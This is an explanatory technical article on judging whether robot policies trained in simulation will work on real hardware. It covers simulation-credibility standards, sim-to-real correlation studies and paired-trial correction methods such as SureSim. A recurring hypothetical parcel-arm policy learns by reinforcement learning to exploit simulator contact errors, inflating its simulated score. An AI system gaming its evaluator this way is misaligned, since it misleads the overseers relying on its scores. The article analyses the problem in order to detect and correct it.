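NASA developed its standard in response to reviews that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The standard covers simulations of all kinds, and NASA highly recommends it for those that support critical decisions. Users must verify and validate the model and record the domain for each. If they go outside either domain or the model's permitted uses, they must attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. Reports to decision makers must also include an estimate of the uncertainty or a clear statement that none is available.

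NASA also has users rate the evidence for a model's validity from 0 to 4:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient |
| 1 | The concept and specifications suit the problem |
| 2 | At least some important results match measurements from a representative system |
| 3 | All important results match measurements on the real system in a representative environment |
| 4 | All results match measurements on the real system in its operating environment, over its whole range of operation |

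A more detailed simulation can replace the measurements at levels 2 to 4 only if it meets the conditions for that level itself. A chain of simulators therefore has to end in measurements. Agreement with a second engine that nobody has compared with a physical system would not raise a robot simulator above level 1. NASA prescribes no minimum level, so each project sets its own thresholds and reports where it falls short.

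The standard's requirements don't mention policies trained inside the simulator. The rule about warnings could still catch an exploit if the engineers defined the validity domain in terms of forces and speeds and checked the finished policy's runs against it. If they described the domain only as "placing parcels on a steel shelf", the pressing policy would fall within it. The 2026 handbook has a section on artificial intelligence, which calls for validation data independent of the training data. But that section covers AI that serves as the model, supplies its inputs or automates part of the modelling work, and doesn't address controllers whose training searched the model for high scores.

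The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote its standard V&V 40 (2018) for computer models of medical devices. Users first state the question the model should help answer. How much evidence they need then depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. NASA uses the same two considerations, influence and consequence, to assess how critical a model is. V&V 40 also requires users to judge how relevant their validation tests are to the intended use. For the parcel arm, tests with gentle pushes would have little relevance to a policy that pushes hard.

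In the European Union, makers of fully automated vehicles need official approval for the driving system before they can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), amended in March 2026 by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, contains the rules. One of its stated purposes is to set criteria for judging manufacturers' test results, particularly those from virtual toolchains, the simulation software used for testing. The regulation gives principles for assessing whether a toolchain is credible and specifies the documents this requires. It also specifies what manufacturers must report once the vehicles are in use, which gives the authorities evidence from real roads.

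A simulation toolchain may be accurate for ordinary driving but inaccurate for a manoeuvre that only an optimized policy would try, so assessing the toolchain alone would not show whether a driving policy exploits it. An assessor would also want to know whether the manufacturer trained the policy in that toolchain or used its scores to choose between versions of it.

The main rules for industrial robots address safety rather than task performance. ISO 10218, an international standard revised in 2025, covers the safety of industrial robots and the installations they work in. The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 sets health and safety requirements for machines and obliges manufacturers to assess risks. A robot arm that jams 40% of its parcels might satisfy both if it endangers nobody.

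A simulator exploit can still matter for safety, for example if a manufacturer uses simulated contact forces in its risk assessment. In the soft-contact simulator, the parcel gives way as the arm pushes, so the force stays moderate. On the real shelf the parcel jams, and an arm that keeps driving towards the same position pushes much harder. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers of learning machines should consider foreseeable hazards from behaviour that is meant to evolve over the machine's life. The pressing policy could press too hard without evolving further, because it learned to press before anyone installed the arm.

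## How paired real trials measure and correct simulated scores

Simulated scores often predict real ones well. In several studies, the policies that did best in a simulator also did best on the robot, and sometimes the two rankings almost matched. This doesn't contradict the argument so far, because few of these policies had been trained for a high score in the simulator that tested them. Engineers who have trained a policy that way need real trials of that same policy, which they can use to correct its simulated score.

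### Simulators that rank policies well

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on recordings of real robots. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm moved like the real one. They also placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and recoloured the objects and the arm to match.

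One comparison covered six policies on one robot and three kinds of task: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.924. Developers sometimes compare policies by how well they predict the actions in held-out recordings, but for the same six policies, the correlation between that measure and real success rates was only 0.308.

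Li and colleagues also introduced a measure that looks only at ranking mistakes and weighs each one by how much it matters. If policies i and j have real success rates rᵢ and rⱼ, the violation between them is

v(i, j) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, averages each policy's largest violation. A score of 0 means the simulator made no ranking mistakes. SIMPLER scored 0.056, so on average a policy's worst misranking involved a real difference of 5.6 percentage points. Ranking by prediction error scored 0.375.

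SIMPLER was less reliable for absolute scores than for rankings. When the researchers varied masses and friction within plausible limits, success rates moved by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. One policy, Octo-Base, had a simulated success rate of 0% with the arm's original colours and 29.3% with one of the recoloured arms. Li and colleagues say they want to compare policies, not to replace real tests.

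*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two newer simulators, REALM and VLA-Arena. The study used five recent vision-language-action models and nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. It changed the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object, and compared the policies under each kind of change. These are the averages:

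| Simulator | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER did far worse here than in its developers' own study, which used other policies and tasks. SIMPLER also lacked two of the nine tasks and any test with new objects. A correlation therefore depends on the policies and tasks as well as the simulator. It is also imprecise with only five policies, since a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

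Two other projects report strong correlations between simulated and real scores. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated rooms from panoramic photographs and compared four kinds of policy, with 100 simulated and 20 real trials for each configuration. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested policies inside a video model trained on recordings of a real two-armed robot. They compared scores across several tasks and stages of each policy's training.

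### What these policies had not done

The policies in these studies learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, most of them from real robots, and their training did not reward high scores in the test simulator. Their simulated scores were still inaccurate, but training had not pushed them towards behaviour that the simulator scored too highly. By contrast, the navigation policies in the Habitat study had trained in Habitat, and the correlation between their simulated and real success rates was only 0.18 until the researchers switched off sliding.

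Some of the imitation policies learned from demonstrations inside a simulator. Lu and colleagues generated demonstrations with scripted movements, and Wang and colleagues had people steer the robot in the video model. A demonstration can succeed because of a simulator error, and a policy may then copy the demonstrated behaviour. But imitation does not search for behaviour that exploits the error more fully.

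*A Practical Recipe* also tested the effect of fine-tuning all five policies on a few demonstrations collected in REALM, the simulator used to score them. This raised the average correlation with real scores from 0.785 to 0.878 and halved the MMRV to 0.015, probably because the policies had handled REALM's unfamiliar images poorly before. Some policies succeeded less often in the simulator after fine-tuning, so the better agreement did not come from higher scores.

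Fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, REALM still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it was worse than before any fine-tuning at showing which changes would hurt a policy most on the real robot. The researchers think the policies had overfitted to a narrow set of simulated tasks. If twenty demonstrations can do this, many thousands of rewarded trials could distort the comparison much more.

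### A correlation measured before training

WoVR+ reports the highest correlation between imagined and real success rates, 0.97 across six pairs of task and policy. In it, Jiang and colleagues extended their earlier world model to several camera views and longer tasks. They ran two policies for each of three tasks, each 120 times in the world model and 120 times on the robot. Each imagined run began from the camera images of a real one.

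With six points, the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.74 to nearly 1. The points also differ in both task and policy. If one task is easy and another hard, both in the world model and in reality, the correlation can be high even when the world model's scores can't be used to pick the better of two policies on either task.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a general bias either. In another WoVR+ test, the world model imitated RoboTwin, a physics simulator. In RoboTwin, 401 of 500 runs succeeded (80%), compared with 480 of 512 runs (94%) from matching starting states in the world model. If the same policy produced both sets, the world model overstated its success rate by about 14 percentage points before any reinforcement learning.

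Jiang and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.97 before they used reinforcement learning. In their main robot experiment, they then updated a policy 50 times, with 512 imagined runs per update, and collected no more real data. In those 25,600 runs, the policy earned reward for whatever the world model counted as success. The trained policy therefore doesn't belong to the group used to measure the correlation, because training selected it for a high score in that model.

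Suppose the parcel arm's engineers have six policies that learned from demonstrations, with these success rates:

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 22% | 27% | 43% | 48% | 64% | 69% |
| Real shelf | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The correlation is 0.99 and the MMRV is 0. The engineers now train a seventh policy, the pressing policy, by reinforcement learning in the simulator, where it scores 95%. A straight line fitted to the first six policies predicts about 93% on the real shelf, but the policy places only 60%.

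Even if the engineers add this policy to the comparison, the correlation falls only to 0.87 and the MMRV rises only to 0.03, about the same as REALM's average. The MMRV stays low because the simulator misranked just one pair of policies, which differ by ten points in reality. An engineer looking at these two figures could easily miss that the simulator had overrated one policy by 35 points.

WoVR+ reports success rates on the robot for policies trained with reinforcement learning, but no matching rates in the world model. Over 20 real runs on each of six tasks, average success rose from 39.2% to 55.8%. This is a clear improvement, but the difference between simulated and real success after training is unknown. The closest substitute is the gap that opened between the world model and LIBERO during training in the earlier WoVR study.

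WoVR+ shows that its world model overestimates success on long tasks. To pack a phone into a box, the robot must complete four stages over about 700 control steps. The researchers compared real recordings with the world model's version of the same runs. When the model generated everything from the first image, objects drifted or disappeared, and it increasingly overestimated how many runs would complete the later stages. These errors appeared without any search for them. The model's estimates stayed closer to reality when it restarted from a real image at each stage.

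On the phone task, one training method left the policy with 4 successes in 20 real runs, compared with 6 in 20 before training, a difference that could easily be chance. The policy failed mostly at the last stage, which Jiang and colleagues blame on too little practice of that stage. Another version, which practised all four stages equally, reached 15 in 20. The two policies' success rates in imagined runs would have helped show whether the first had also learned to exploit the world model.

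### What real trials establish on their own

Real trials have no simulator error, so engineers only have to deal with chance. If a policy's true failure rate is p, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, engineers need enough trials to make this probability at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

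Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.0485. For 1%, it takes 299. As a rough rule, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n at the same confidence.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder, et al., 2025) reports that most robotics studies test a policy in only a small number of real trials, such as 20 to 40. Twenty successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 14%. A single failure considerably increases the number of trials needed. Engineers who want to allow for one failure and still show a failure rate below 5% need 93 trials, and they have to choose that plan before they start.

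The calculation assumes that the policy stays fixed. Suppose engineers test a version that fails 5% of the time, change it after its first failure and start counting again. If each new version also fails 5% of the time, each has a 4.85% chance of passing all 59 trials, and the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 39%.

It also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work. If the laboratory uses only new, dry boxes, 59 successes are weak evidence of how the robot will handle damp or dented ones. If all 59 trials use one parcel in one compartment, they are closer to repeats of a single trial than to a sample of the warehouse's work.

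The pressing policy cannot place every parcel. If it places 60 of 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving that interval would take 400 trials. Simulation can sometimes reduce the number of real trials needed.

### Correcting the simulated score

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. Engineers draw a large set of test conditions, such as objects and starting positions, and run the policy on all of them in the simulator. They pick some of these conditions at random and run the policy on the real robot there too, which gives them paired trials. They then estimate the real success rate as

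estimate = average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

The second term, the correction, has the expected value J_real(π) − J_sim(π), which is the simulator error e(π) with its sign reversed. The first term has the expected value J_sim(π), so the expected values add up to J_real(π). The estimate is therefore correct on average however wrong the simulator is, even for a policy that exploits it, because the pairs measure how much that particular policy gains from the simulator's errors.

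Suppose the pressing policy places 95% of parcels in 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it places 60% on the real shelf and 94% in the simulator. The corrected estimate is

0.95 + (0.60 − 0.94) = 0.61

The same numbers in a different order show what the simulation has contributed:

0.60 + (0.95 − 0.94) = 0.61

The estimate starts from the real result. The 100 paired conditions appear slightly harder than average in simulation, so the method adds one point. The high simulated score affects the estimate only through this adjustment.

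SureSim belongs to a family of statistical methods called prediction-powered inference, which use a few reliable measurements to correct many easily obtained predictions. For example, astronomers can use it when a computer has classified many galaxies and people have checked a few.

Each simulated run should match its paired real run as closely as possible. Badithela and colleagues scanned the real background, copied the camera positions and used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and in reality. A gripper that lands a few millimetres to one side can still turn a success into a failure, so a single simulated run is a poor predictor of its real counterpart. For each real run, they therefore averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions.

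The engineers also tuned the simulated lighting until the policy scored as high as possible, which could inflate its simulated scores. The paired trials remove any such inflation if the engineers finish tuning before the trials and do not change the simulator afterwards.

### When the simulation adds nothing

An estimate can be right on average and still be less precise than the real trials alone. If N is the number of simulated runs and n the number of pairs, the squared standard error of the estimate is approximately

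(variance of simulated scores)/N + (variance of real − simulated)/n

With 10,000 simulated runs, the first part is tiny. The second depends on whether the simulator and the robot tend to succeed and fail in the same conditions. If the outcomes in a pair are unrelated, their variances add up. For the pressing policy this gives

√[ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.94 × 0.06)/100 ] ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. The 100 real trials alone have a standard error of 4.9 points, so the engineers would do better to ignore the simulation.

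Better pairing could hardly reduce the standard error for this policy. Even if every parcel it drops in the simulator were also one it fails to place on the real shelf, the best match these success rates allow, the standard error would fall only to 4.7 points. The policy succeeds with almost every parcel in the simulator, including most of those that jam in reality, so the simulated results give little information about which ones will jam.

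The simulator is more useful for a policy that fails in the same places in simulation as on the real shelf. Suppose another policy is tested in 100 pairs of trials. It succeeds in both trials in 55 pairs, only on the real shelf in 5, only in the simulator in 10, and in neither in 30. Its real success rate is also 60%, but the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 3.9 points. Engineers would need roughly 160 real trials to get the same standard error without the simulator.

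Badithela and colleagues measured how many real trials simulation saved when they tested two policies on a physical Franka arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. The second was π₀, a general-purpose policy that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Runs could earn partial credit, such as for a successful grasp. In each comparison, they used 60 pairs and asked how many more real trials they would have needed without simulation to get an equally narrow 90% confidence interval.

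| Policy and test | Correlation within pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, the three easier positions | About −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulated objects narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation would have helped little. In a check with π₀ that went up to 50,000 simulated runs, the interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000 because the 60 pairs limited its precision.

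In the last row, leaving out the hardest starting position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict. π₀ succeeded often from the other three positions, and the simulator didn't predict which objects would cause the remaining failures.

SureSim's guarantee requires the extra simulated conditions to come from the same distribution as the paired ones. The experiments met this requirement only approximately, because the extra objects came from online collections of 3D models. The researchers removed kinds of object that had no counterpart in the real set, but the rest may still have been easier or harder to grasp than the paired ones. For the parcel arm, if the 10,000 simulated runs used smaller parcels and succeeded 99% of the time instead of 95%, the corrected estimate would rise from 61% to 65% only because the simulated parcels were smaller.

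### Giving the simulation less weight

Engineers can avoid the loss of precision by counting the simulated adjustment only in part, with a weight λ:

estimate = real average + λ × (average of all simulated scores − simulated average in the pairs)

A weight of 1 gives SureSim's correction and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Statisticians call this technique control variates. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, give the weight that minimizes the variance when the simulated average is known precisely:

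λ = Cov(real, simulated) / Var(simulated)

With this weight, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between paired outcomes. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by about half. If the outcomes are uncorrelated, the weight is 0, and the pressing policy's standard error stays at 4.9 points instead of rising to 5.4.

Engineers have to estimate the best weight from a limited number of pairs. Badithela and colleagues warn that a common method of calculating confidence intervals for control variates can then make the intervals too narrow. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, these intervals appeared to contain the true average less often as the researchers added simulated runs.

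Their own safeguard, a variant called SureSim-UB, calculates one interval with the simulation and another from the real trials alone. It assigns three quarters of the permitted chance of error to the first interval and one quarter to the second. At the promised confidence level, both intervals contain the true value, so it lies where they overlap. This limits the damage from a useless simulator, but it did not beat the real trials alone in the experiment where the correlation was close to zero.

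Hemo and colleagues use control variates during training to estimate how good a policy's actions are. Real experience determines what the policy should learn, and simulated data only reduce the noise. They prove that the expected update is the same as with real data alone if one knows how much more or less often each situation occurs in reality than in simulation. In that case, a simulator error cannot raise the estimate on average. Training still needs real data, either collected during training or recorded earlier.

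### Why retraining voids the correction

The correction belongs to one policy. Suppose the engineers measure it for policy π and then continue training in the simulator until they have a new policy, π′. If they subtract the old error from the new simulated score, they get

J_sim(π′) − e(π) = J_real(π′) + [ e(π′) − e(π) ]

The bracketed term is the change in simulator error e during the additional training. Training favours a larger e as much as a better real score, so the engineers have no reason to expect this term to be zero.

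For example, suppose the arm starts with a policy that squares parcels up. It places 95% of parcels in the simulator and 94% on the real shelf, so the correction is −1 point. After more training, the arm learns to press parcels against the side of the compartment, and its simulated score rises to 97%. The engineers carefully measured the correction, but they measured it on the old policy. Applied to the new policy, it gives an estimate of 96%, while the arm places about 60% of real parcels.

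Building the correction into the reward can't prevent this, because subtracting one point from every policy's simulated score doesn't change which policy scores highest.

Changing the simulator requires less retesting than changing the policy. If the engineers improve the contact model but keep the policy, the real trials remain valid, and they only have to rerun the simulated ones. But if they adjusted the contact model to fit those same pairs, the remaining difference between simulated and real scores will look smaller than it is, and they need some new pairs to measure it.

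A new policy always needs new real trials, though a few may be enough to reveal a large change. Suppose the engineers run the retrained arm on ten parcels and investigate when it places seven or fewer. A policy that still places 94% of parcels would lead them to investigate about 2% of the time, and one that places 60% would do so about 83% of the time. Even if the arm passes this check, the engineers need a full set of new pairs before they can correct its simulated score.
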